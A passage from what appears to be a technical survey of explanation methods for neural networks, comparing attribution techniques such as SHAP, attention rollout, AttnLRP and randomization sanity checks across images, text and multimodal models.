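Regions match expert units much better than patches do, as we would expect from premise 2 if "feature" means a region. But the bottom row shows that on the surgery pictures, the best score comes from not dividing the picture at all. When the whole picture is one group, the formula reduces to the share of the picture that the largest organ occupies, so a large liver is enough for a high score. Small units score low even when they lie entirely inside an organ. For example, a patch that covers 2% of the picture, inside an organ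 that covers 40%, has a match of only 0.05. The formula measures how well a group outlines a whole organ, not whether a surgeon can recognise a piece of one.

On text, the smallest units matched the experts' categories best. For politeness, single words scored 0.685, against 0.635 for phrases and 0.611 for sentences, and the gap was wider on the emotion dataset. This looks like evidence against premise 3.

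For politeness, however, the scoring formula made it almost certain that single words would do at least as well as phrases. The formula compares a group of words with lists of polite and rude expressions, sorted into categories such as gratitude and apology. It finds the category that fits the group best and averages the words' similarity to it. Suppose "thanks" has a similarity of 0.9 to gratitude and 0.3 to apology, and "sorry" has the reverse. Each word scores 0.9 separately, but the average falls to 0.6 when they are grouped, because they must share a category. Splitting a phrase into words can therefore never lower the score. The score also doesn't reflect any difference between a phrase's meaning and that of its words, which is where using phrases would help.

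The remedies from the previous sections do not consistently beat simpler features on this benchmark. The interaction-based groups scored slightly below single words on politeness (0.677) and less than half as high on emotion. The concept-based groups did worse than superpixels on all three image datasets. But on the astronomical time series, interaction-based groups reached 0.257, while the best plain time slices reached only 0.056. Grouping helps most when individual raw features have little meaning on their own. *T-FIX* (2025) extends the comparison with expert knowledge to explanations written as text.

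### Features from sparse autoencoders

If the meaning of words depends too much on context, perhaps attribution should score features that the model forms after reading the context. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts a language model's internal activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, almost all of which are zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing, and usually label it by looking at the texts that make its value largest. For example, a single feature might respond to faint praise such as "not bad".

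Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this idea in October 2026. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and an autoencoder that turns the activations of its seventh layer into 32,768 features. The texts were SST-2 film-review sentences. The experiment had three stages:

1. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict a sentence's sentiment from the features at its last token. A linear probe used all 32,768 features and was 76.1% accurate. A small neural network used 116 frequently active features and was 73.5% accurate.
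2. They used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to score the features' contributions to each probe's output.
3. They changed features inside GPT-2, by setting them to zero or increasing them, and measured how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

For the neural probe, the three attribution methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed much less with the effects of increasing each feature inside GPT-2. The correlation with the size of the effect was 0.28 for both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and 0.20 for gradient times input, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. All three correlations with the direction of the effect were slightly negative, and none was significant. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right.

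A second test used 100 pairs of sentences with a known difference. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.792. AUROC is the chance that a changed feature gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.520, although GPT-2's output still shifted in the expected direction in 77% of those pairs. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The position of the edit may also matter, because they added the clauses at the end of the sentence, where they read the features, while a deleted word could be anywhere.

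The weak correlations support only limited conclusions, because SHAP explained the probes while the interventions measured effects in GPT-2. SHAP values are exact for the linear probe, yet their correlation with the size of the effects in GPT-2 was only 0.26. Some of the mismatch must therefore come from the difference between the probe and the language model, not from attribution errors. The results also come from one layer of one small, old model, on one task.

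Context matters for these features too. Among the features active in a sentence, SHAP scores for that sentence had a weak positive correlation with the direction of the effects (0.14 for the linear probe), while scores averaged over many sentences had a negative one (−0.31). A feature's average score is thus a poor guide to what it does in a particular sentence, just as the usual meaning of "bad" is a poor guide to its meaning in "not bad". The study also replaced the handful of words in a review with thousands of candidate features but did not test whether people could recognise what those features meant, so their tangibility is still an assumption.

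### Varying meaning while keeping the number fixed

Images and sentences differ in both the meaning and the number of their features, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) varied the number separately in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They showed 3,800 people models that behaved identically but differed in how many features they displayed and whether their workings were visible. People predicted the models' output best when the workings were visible and there were few features, but visible workings made them worse at noticing the models' large mistakes.

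No experiment with heatmaps appears to have varied tangibility alone. The comparison between the hospital tag and the blur comes close, since the X-rays all had the same number of pixels. But the tag is a small mark and the blur covers the background, so the clues differ in size as well as in how easy they are to recognise.

The nearest study with human subjects uses tabular data. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well they understood each column of two datasets, one about telecoms customers and one about smokers' health. For each dataset they built two five-feature models, one using the most informative features and the other using the most understandable features from a shortlist of informative ones. For the health data, the second model used age and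 weight in place of a liver enzyme and serum creatinine. Accuracy hardly changed.

Software then turned SHAP scores into sentences, such as one saying that a customer was predicted to leave because of a month-to-month contract. When 59 people rated the explanations separately on a scale from 10 to 50, those with understandable features scored 1.03 points higher for telecoms and 0.08 points higher for health, and neither difference was significant. When another 60 people saw the explanations in pairs and chose the one they understood better, the estimated chance that they chose the one with understandable features was 64.5% for telecoms and about 72% for health, both significantly above one half.

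This mildly supports premise 1. The two sets of features were not very different, sharing two of five features in the telecoms data and three of five in the health data. Their average ratings differed by only 0.20 and 0.25 points. Participants also reported what they felt they understood, but nobody tested whether they could predict the model's output any better. Because the two models used different features, the explanations differed in content as well as clarity. A cleaner experiment would use the same model and scores for all participants, but label a column "age" for half of them and "x12" for the rest.

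## Transformers and models that take images and text together

Images and text differ less technically than they did when the first saliency papers appeared, because transformers now process both. A vision transformer turns each patch of an image into an embedding, then passes the embeddings through the same kind of layers that a language model applies to tokens. An attribution rule for those layers can therefore run on either images or text.

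A transformer represents each image patch as an embedding of hundreds of numbers, so a saliency method has to reduce the gradient with respect to that embedding to a single score, as it does for a word. But a patch's embedding is computed from its pixels, so a small change to the patch still gives a possible picture.

### Attention rollout

Transformers also produce numbers that look like ready-made attributions. In each attention layer, every token updates its embedding with a weighted sum of vectors from the tokens it can read:

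output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the value vector the layer computes from token i. The attention weights aᵢ are never negative and add up to 1. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

The weights in a late layer don't point straight back to the input, because by then each embedding mixes information from many tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout to combine the layers. The version that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies to vision transformers has four steps:

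1. Average each layer's attention weights over its heads to get a matrix Ā.
2. Mix in each token's own previous embedding, which the layer adds back through a residual connection: Â = ½Ā + ½I.
3. Multiply the matrices of all the layers together.
4. Read off the row for the classification token, an extra token from which the model computes its answer.

Suppose a two-layer model processes "not bad". In layer 1, "bad" attends to "not" with a weight of 0.8 and to itself with a weight of 0.2, while the other tokens attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the classification token attends to "bad" with a weight of 1. The last layer's weights alone would attribute the output only to "bad". With rollout, "not" gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and "bad" gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The other 0.5 stays with the classification token.

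Researchers used rollout on language before vision, as *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) notes, whereas they used the plain gradient on images before text.

### The dispute over attention weights

A larger attention weight doesn't always mean a larger contribution to the output. Suppose value vectors are single numbers, and word A has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 1, while word B has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 6. A contributes 0.8 and B contributes 1.2, although A has four times the weight. Attention weights also can't mark evidence against an answer, because they are never negative. Rollout produces the same map for every class, so a photograph of a dog and a cat gets one map for both labels.

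Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, argues that attention shows where a model routes information, not whether that information decided the output. He cites experiments that changed a language model's attention weights without changing its predictions. The best-known paper on this, Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), drew a reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter called *Attention is not not Explanation*. If other weights give the same answer, the model's weights aren't a unique explanation, but they may still have affected the output.

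*AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on a model that generates text, which rollout wasn't designed for. The paper's own method weakens the attention to a token and measures how the output changes. The task was to find labelled objects in photographs and marked answers in passages of text. Rollout's average precision was 43.6 on the photographs, compared with 65.5 for AtMan, and 23.1 on the passages, compared with 73.7. On photographs, the last two patches received large scores wherever the object was, possibly because each token in such a model can attend only to earlier ones.

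### Gradients and relevance through attention

Chefer, Gur and Wolf made rollout specific to an answer by bringing in the gradient. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, recount that the group at first combined the gradient with relevance scores, then found that the gradient alone worked better in layers that connect two inputs. The simpler rule works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient ∇A of the class score with respect to every attention weight A.
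2. Multiply each weight by its gradient, replace negative products with zero, and average over the heads: Ā = mean of max(0, ∇A × A).
3. Start with R = I and update it at every layer: R ← R + ĀR.
4. Read off the classification token's row.

A weight now counts only if raising it would raise the chosen score, so the maps for "dog" and "cat" can differ. But step 2 discards all the evidence against the answer.

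Layer-wise relevance propagation keeps negative evidence and covers every layer, but its basic rule doesn't suit transformers. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalisation, which rescales each embedding to a standard size, as the main reasons why gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. Achtibat and colleagues explain that a straightforward linear approximation of the normalisation step loses about 99% of the relevance to a hidden constant. Their method, AttnLRP, has a separate rule for each type of operation:

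- Linear layers divide relevance in proportion to what each unit sent, as before.
- Activation functions and normalisation pass relevance back unchanged.
- When an attention weight multiplies a value, each gets half of the product's relevance.
- The softmax function turns raw attention scores xᵢ into weights sᵢ that add up to 1. Its rule is Rᵢ = xᵢ(R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ), where R′ is the relevance of the weights.

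In the example with words A and B, the output is 2.0, of which 1.2 comes from B's attention weight multiplied by its value. AttnLRP splits this 1.2 equally, sending 0.6 back through B's value and 0.6 through its attention weight to the embeddings that determined the weight. Shapley values also split the product x₁x₂ equally between its two factors.

Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods on a vision transformer and on the language model Llama 2. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens first, then repeated the test with the lowest-scoring tokens first, and measured the area between the two curves. A larger area is better, but the columns have different scales:

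| Method | Photographs (ImageNet) | Film reviews (IMDB) | Next word (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout (Chefer) | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Rules from *XAI for Transformers* | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
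| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

A method's origin was a poor guide to which data it worked on. Rollout, which came from language research, did better than random scores on photographs but worse than random on text. SmoothGrad, which came from image research, did no better than random on photographs.

AttnLRP did best in all three columns, but not with the same settings. Noise was pronounced in the vision transformer and not visible in the language model, so Achtibat and colleagues added a noise-reducing rule for images only. The same addition raised the older relevance rules from 2.53 to 6.06 on photographs, almost level with AttnLRP. Nearly all of the improvement on images therefore came from reducing noise, while the improvement on text came from the new treatment of attention. (A later section covers M4, a benchmark that also compares transformer methods on both.)

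*Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier relevance rules leave out positional encoding, the numbers that represent each token's position in a transformer's input. An explanation without it can't attribute a prediction to word order, which is the only difference between "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

### How much comes from each modality

A vision-language model takes a picture and a text and produces one output, so researchers can compare the scores of patches and words within a single network. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, do this with Shapley values. They estimate a value φⱼ for every patch and text token, then add up the absolute values for each modality:

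Φ_text = Σ |φⱼ| over the text tokens, Φ_image = Σ |φⱼ| over the patches

text share = Φ_text / (Φ_text + Φ_image)

The alternative of deleting the picture and measuring the drop in accuracy fails when the task is to judge whether a caption matches the picture. If the picture shows a dog and the caption describes a cat, the right answer is "no match". The model will still give that answer without the picture, so the picture will appear not to matter.

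On photographs with matching captions, the text share was 50.3% for CLIP, 35.5% for LXMERT and between 56.6% and 64.1% for four versions of ALBEF. Models can therefore rely more on either text or images. The share hardly correlated with accuracy. One version of ALBEF rejected every caption in a benchmark of altered captions and still had a text share of about 62%, so a balanced share doesn't show that a model interprets images correctly.

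Unequal numbers of features can distort each modality's share of the attribution. Suppose an image has 196 patches, each with an absolute score of 0.01, and the text has 12 words, each with a score of 0.10. The patches add up to 1.96 and the words to 1.20, so the text share is 38%. If we compare the average patch with the average word instead, the text share is 91%. Using totals raises the share of the modality with more features, while using averages lowers the image's share when much of the picture is empty background.

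Parcalabescu and Frank try to keep the number of image patches close to the number of text tokens by using more and smaller patches for longer texts. Most of their examples had 16 patches. Adjusting the patches removes the largest imbalances, but the image's share still depends on the grid. In a model that adds up its evidence, a large patch with +0.5 in one half and −0.5 in the other scores zero, while two smaller patches would add 1 to the image's total, because the total sums absolute values. Sampling errors can inflate the total for the same reason, since they don't cancel. Parcalabescu and Frank report that the number of samples has little effect on averages over a dataset, but that doesn't show how much error remains in the share for a single picture.

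Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, calculated both kinds of share for six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They scored whole frames and words. For FrozenBiLM, an early model that sees 10 frames, the two calculations gave these results on one dataset:

| Calculation | Video | Question | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals | 9% | 33% | 58% |
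| Averages per feature | 31% | 46% | 23% |

The answer options range from the most important part of the input to the least. Video contributed less than an equal share of the total in five of the six models. The exception, VideoLLaMA3, also saw the most frames (up to 180). Each frame still contributed less than a word in that model, so video's high total may be due in large part to the number of frames. Video's contribution rose when Pollard and Wray added more wrong answers to the questions, so its share also depends on the test's design.

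Recent papers handle the counts in different ways. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) averages the scores within each modality and keeps their signs, to measure whether the text pushes a model towards the answer it would give without the picture. *Lluna* (2026) avoids the problem by treating each whole modality as a single feature, so two modalities require only four subsets to be run. In its tests, audio contributed most on one dataset, text on three and clinical data on another. However, a single score for the image doesn't show which parts of it mattered.

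### Explaining a long answer

When a model writes a long answer, each output token has its own attributions, and explaining the whole response means combining them. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, divide the Shapley values for each output token t by the sum of their absolute values, then average over the T output tokens:

φⱼ = (1/T) Σₜ ( φⱼᵗ / Σₖ |φₖᵗ| )

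The division stops a few output tokens from dominating the average. But if a patch supports one output word and counts against another, the two effects can cancel.

The study used 36 image patches for most samples and measured text shares of 85% to 97% when four models answered questions about pictures. The image's share was 1 to 30 percentage points higher when the models explained their answers. A high text share doesn't prove that a model ignored the picture when answering, because the text included the instructions and the question itself, which any model needs in order to answer. The models had 7 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

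Reasoning models complicate attribution further because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. The answer may depend mostly on those steps, which may in turn depend on the image. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an officer's cap is the important clue. Scoring only the image's direct effect on the answer ranked the cap 164th out of 176 patches. Following the strongest path through the reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to 2nd.

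Their method, VTRACE, works as follows:

1. For every pair of tokens, measure how strongly the earlier one contributes to the later one's update in the attention layers. Subtract the average value vector of the token's modality first, so that the score reflects what is specific to that patch or word.
2. Put these direct contributions in a matrix, scale it so that its largest entry is about 1, and call the result W.
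3. Add up all the paths, with a factor γ that weights them by length: R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I.
4. Score each token by the paths that start at it or pass through it on the way to the chosen output.
5. Rescale the patches' scores so that the image and the text each get the right share of the total.

For step 3, suppose that γ is 1 and a patch contributes 0.1 directly to the answer. The patch also contributes 0.5 to "badge" and 0.4 to "wearing", which contribute 0.6 and 0.5 to the answer, respectively. Its total contribution is 0.1 + (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6, or six times its direct contribution.

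Step 5 uses Shapley values with each modality as one feature. If D is the fall in the response's log-probability when software masks part of the input, then

φ_image = ½ (D_image + D_both − D_text)

If the falls are 3 for the image, 5 for the text and 6 for both, the image gets 2 and the text gets 4. VTRACE then scales the patches' scores so that they add up to the image's share, a third of the total, however many patches there are.

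Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six visual reasoning benchmarks. The insertion score measures how quickly the original response becomes likely again as they restore the top-ranked tokens, so higher is better. The deletion score measures how likely it remains as they remove them, so lower is better. These are some of the results for the model Qwen3-VL-8B, with patches and words ranked together:

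| Method | MMStar: insertion / deletion | MathVista: insertion / deletion | MMMU: insertion / deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.501 / 0.273 | 0.501 / 0.331 | 0.604 / 0.241 |
| AttnLRP | 0.529 / 0.219 | 0.512 / 0.274 | 0.615 / 0.191 |
| FlashTrace | 0.554 / 0.204 | 0.574 / 0.241 | 0.629 / 0.178 |
| VTRACE | 0.581 / 0.180 | 0.647 / 0.178 | 0.660 / 0.159 |

FlashTrace also follows contributions through the reasoning, but only for a limited number of steps. VTRACE improved insertion by 7.1% and deletion by 18.0% across all six benchmarks.

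Most of VTRACE's gain came from tracing the paths. Its average insertion score fell from 0.610 to 0.470 without path tracing, but only to 0.602 without the rescaling in step 5. So the imbalance between patches and words visibly affected the heatmaps but had little effect on this test.

The test can also understate how much a late word in the response depends on the image. To score each word, Yuan and colleagues give the model all the original words before it. If the reasoning has already mentioned a badge, the model can still predict "officer" after they delete the badge from the picture.

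### Attribution while the model writes

Even an efficient method is inconvenient if it has to wait for a long response to finish. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, show the image regions behind each reasoning step as the model writes. They score regions because a single patch may contain only an edge or a bit of texture. Their method, vStream, learns from attention weights how much masking a region would matter:

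1. Use a separate vision model to group the patches into regions, typically 16 to 128 of them.
2. For each training example, hide 32 random sets of regions and measure the change in the log-probability of the text.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts this change from the attention each head pays to the regions. The formula has one coefficient per head.
4. When the model is in use, apply the formula to the attention weights that it computes anyway.

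The formula takes about 4.5 hours to train on one graphics processor. Kang, Han and colleagues tested it on four reasoning models. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the average results were:

| Method | Prediction of masking effects | Drop after removing the top 5 regions | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
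| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

vStream roughly matched AttnLRP and was about 100 times faster. Its training gave it an advantage, because it learned to predict the kind of effect that the tests measure.

The results also bear on the dispute over attention. Average attention predicted the effects of masking only slightly better than random scores did, but the same weights predicted them well once the formula had learned which heads mattered. So the attention weights contain useful information about what the model relies on, and averaging over the heads hides most of it.

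### Explaining one modality at a time

Agarwal mainly argues that researchers should stop explaining each modality separately. He imagines a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. One method highlights the lungs and another the word "cough" in the notes. Both maps look sensible, but they would look the same if the model had ignored the X-ray and learned that "cough" usually goes with pneumonia.

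We can test the argument on four simple models. Each outputs 0 with neither input and 1 with both, but they combine the inputs differently:

| Model | Image alone | Text alone | Drop without image | Drop without text | Shapley values (image, text) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the text | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Adds the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
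| Needs both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | +1 |
| Needs either one | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 |

The bottom row supports Agarwal. Removing either input alone doesn't change the output, so separate occlusion maps of the image and the text would both be blank, even though the model needs at least one of them. Computing Shapley values for both modalities together doesn't solve the problem either, because only the interaction separates the bottom three models, as with "not bad".

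His pneumonia example is less convincing, because it belongs in the top row. Removing the X-ray has no effect there, so an occlusion map of the X-ray would be blank. A map could still highlight the lungs if it showed attention weights, or if software stretched tiny scores to fill the colour scale. Showing occlusion maps of each input on one shared scale would reveal the shortcut without interaction scores.

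Agarwal proposes three requirements for explanations of such models. They should reflect how much the model depends on each modality, identify parts of each input that are both sufficient and necessary for the output, and stay stable under small changes. The formula for the dependence requirement is

ΔE ≥ αΔf − β

where Δf is the change in the output when someone removes a modality, ΔE is the change in that modality's explanation, and α and β are constants. This rules out explanations that understate a modality's role, but not ones that exaggerate it. If the model ignores the X-ray, Δf is zero and every explanation passes, including the one that highlights the lungs.

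Some evidence suggests that interactions between modalities matter in real models. When Parcalabescu and Frank replaced matching captions with random ones, LXMERT's text share rose from 35.5% to 62.8%, so the image's importance depended on its caption. ProxySPEX's scores for combinations of inputs also predicted a caption-matching model's output better than separate scores did. Agarwal illustrates the problem with examples but doesn't measure how often separate explanations mislead people.

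Some methods use one input to help explain the other. In *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023) replace as much of CLIP's internal representation of a picture with noise as they can while keeping the parts that carry information about the caption. They then do the same for the caption, using the picture. They report that this works better than gradient, attention and feature-removal methods on ordinary captions and chest X-rays. However, the method produces separate maps for the picture and the caption, and neither shows which word goes with which region.

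## Randomization tests on images and on text

A heatmap that looks right might look just as right if the model had learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a simple test for this:

1. Compute a heatmap of a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the network's top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers. Compute the heatmap again.
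3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original.

If the heatmap stays the same throughout, it can't depend on what the network learned in training.

They also ran a version of the test that randomizes the data instead of the weights. They shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new pictures, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

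### Outlines from untrained networks

Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. The plain gradient's maps changed when the weights were randomized, and the researchers judged that Grad-CAM's did too. Guided Backpropagation failed the test because its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. This method computes a gradient but discards negative values at each layer on the way back, which gives crisp outlines. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

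The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. A viewer who sees a bird's outline in such a map may assume that the network recognised a bird, although the outline comes from the photograph itself.

A one-layer network shows how this can happen. It slides a 3-by-3 filter w over the picture, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

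∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σ a(i+k, j+l) · w(k, l)

The sum covers the nine positions around the pixel, and a is 1 where the filter's response was positive and 0 elsewhere. In a flat area, the filter responds everywhere or nowhere, so all the pixels get the same gradient. Near an edge, the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and so does the gradient. This happens even when the weights are untrained, but it requires an image, because text has no such edges.

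### The input multiplier

The bird was still visible in the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input after several stages of randomization, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. But when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The input multiplier is responsible, because it stays the same when the weights change. An invented picture with four pixels shows the effect:

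| Brightness | Gradient, trained | Gradient, random | Product, trained | Product, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −2 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 3 | −1 | 2.7 | −0.9 |

The products have opposite signs at both lit pixels. But if the software colours pixels by absolute value, both maps highlight the bright pixel, show the dim one faintly and leave the black ones blank.

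Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, defended Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to invent, against an earlier version of the study. About 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, these pixels score zero whatever the model's weights, and the shared zeros push the rank correlation of absolute scores towards 1. When they counted only the other pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomized. Multiplying a digit by two unrelated lists of random numbers gave products with an average correlation of 0.424, so multiplying by the pixel values accounts for practically all of the remaining correlation. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero.

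So the scores do depend on the weights, but the usual way of displaying them hides this. Completeness gives another sign of the dependence, because the sum of the scores approached zero as the network became random. Heatmap software hides that sign too when it stretches every map to the full colour scale. Sundararajan and Taly examined only digits, and they argued only that this test had not shown Integrated Gradients to be untrustworthy.

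### Inception and BERT

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) compared the multiplier's effect on images and text. They ran the randomization test on an Inception image classifier and on a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of SST-2 sentences. For each model, they computed Integrated Gradients with and without the multiplier and repeated the randomization ten times per layer.

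On images, the maps without the multiplier looked random from the third stage on, while those with it kept the picture's outline. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares matching patches of two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. The maps' SSIM was about half as high without the multiplier as with it.

The text experiments used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. The median was close to zero with and without the multiplier. For sentences such as "it is such a fantastic movie", the highlighting looked arbitrary as soon as the classifier's top layer was randomized.

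Kokhlikyan and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that embeddings don't have the visible structure of a picture. The second is that the researchers summed the signed values over the embedding dimensions to get one score per token, so positive and negative values cancelled, which removed the multiplier's effect.

A short calculation makes this more precise. Suppose the gradients in a random network are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. The typical size of a score is then

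- pixel: s · |x − x′|
- token: s · ‖e − e′‖

where e′ is the baseline embedding. Between a black pixel and a white one, |x − x′| goes from nothing to its maximum, so the picture shows through. The lengths ‖e − e′‖ may be much the same for all the words in a sentence, and then no pattern shows through. The sign of the sum is random in either case. What protects text is therefore that its tokens lie at similar distances from the baseline, and a baseline that was very close to some words and far from others would leave a trace of the input there too.

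They also measured infidelity, the error in using the scores to predict how changes to the input affect the output. As they randomized the networks, infidelity rose enormously for Inception and stayed low for BERT, which they took as a sign that the text explanations were more trustworthy. But low infidelity in a randomized BERT means that the randomized network is easy to predict, and is not evidence about explanations of the trained network.

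### Does the difference come from the data?

Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that the findings for images "do not directly transfer to text". Their appendix weakens this considerably, because there they used the same measure for both:

| | Inception, images | BERT, text |
|---|---|---|
| Measure in the main comparison | Structural similarity | Cosine similarity |
| Result with the multiplier | Outline remains | Median near 0 |
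| Result without the multiplier | About half as similar | Median near 0 |
| Rank correlation, with or without | Near 0 after the first stage | Median near 0, more spread out |

The image maps changed as completely as the text maps did, as measured by rank correlation. The correlations varied more for text, as we should expect with short inputs. For example, "It is such a fantastic movie" has seven tokens, including a special one at the start, and rank correlations between unrelated lists of seven numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.4. The averages in the appendix cover only ten examples of each type.

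Cosine similarity can also make unrelated maps look similar. Two unrelated lists of signed scores have an average cosine of about zero, but for random numbers between 0 and 1 the average is about 0.75. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) ran the test on 28 images with a vision transformer. After full randomization, Integrated Gradients maps had a cosine similarity of 0.63 to the originals but a rank correlation of only 0.09. RISE, which hides random parts of the picture, had a cosine similarity of 0.999 and a rank correlation of −0.08. Rank correlation can also be the higher score. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), after a network's last three layers were randomized, maps from a method called SplitLRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals but a structural similarity of only about 0.5.

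The networks also differed, since Inception is convolutional and BERT is a transformer. Even on images, architecture alone can change whether a method passes the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) tested gradient-based maps on three detectors. The maps for EfficientDet-D0 passed, those for SSD did not respond to randomized weights, and those for Faster R-CNN showed a checkerboard pattern that remained when the weights were random.

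Text heatmaps can also fail the test. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, worked with BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both on four datasets of headlines, film reviews and biographies. They compared each trained classifier with an "untrained" copy, in which they randomized the layers on top of the pretrained network. They also compared it with a second classifier that they had trained in the same way from a different random start. The table shows the average overlap between the top 25% of tokens, as a percentage of all the tokens in either list:

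| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 65 | 29 |

The gradient's top tokens were as similar between a trained and an untrained classifier as between two trained ones. Only Kernel SHAP clearly distinguished trained from untrained classifiers, and its lists still overlapped by 85% for RoBERTa on full film reviews, compared with about 14% expected for random lists.

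This seems to contradict the BERT result of Kokhlikyan and colleagues. Zafar and colleagues left the pretrained layers intact, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the scores in Kokhlikyan and colleagues' study changed at the first stage, when only the top layer was random. A more likely reason is that Kokhlikyan and colleagues added up signed values, while Zafar and colleagues took the L2 norm, which discards the sign. They chose the norm because the dot product usually did much worse in their deletion test. A random top layer can reverse the direction of a word's effect on the output without much changing the size of that effect. Kernel SHAP fits this explanation, because it gives each token one signed score and needs no norm.

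Adebayo and colleagues saw the same thing in photographs, where the signed scores changed immediately and the absolute scores hardly changed. Much of the supposed difference between images and text therefore comes from comparing absolute scores with signed ones. The remaining difference is that the multiplier carries an outline into an image map, which it can't do for a sentence.

### Objections to the test

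Failing the test may have more to do with the task than with the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a picture of a digit contains nothing but the digit. A good map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may do the same because there is nothing else to highlight. Photographs in ImageNet often have a single centred object, which raises the same problem.

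They therefore built tasks in which the correct map is known and a random network is unlikely to produce it. In one dataset, each image contains two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determines the label. A network trained on these pairs was about 77% accurate. Its Guided Backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso, while the maps for a random network highlighted both photographs. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation passes the randomization test, as the plain gradient does.

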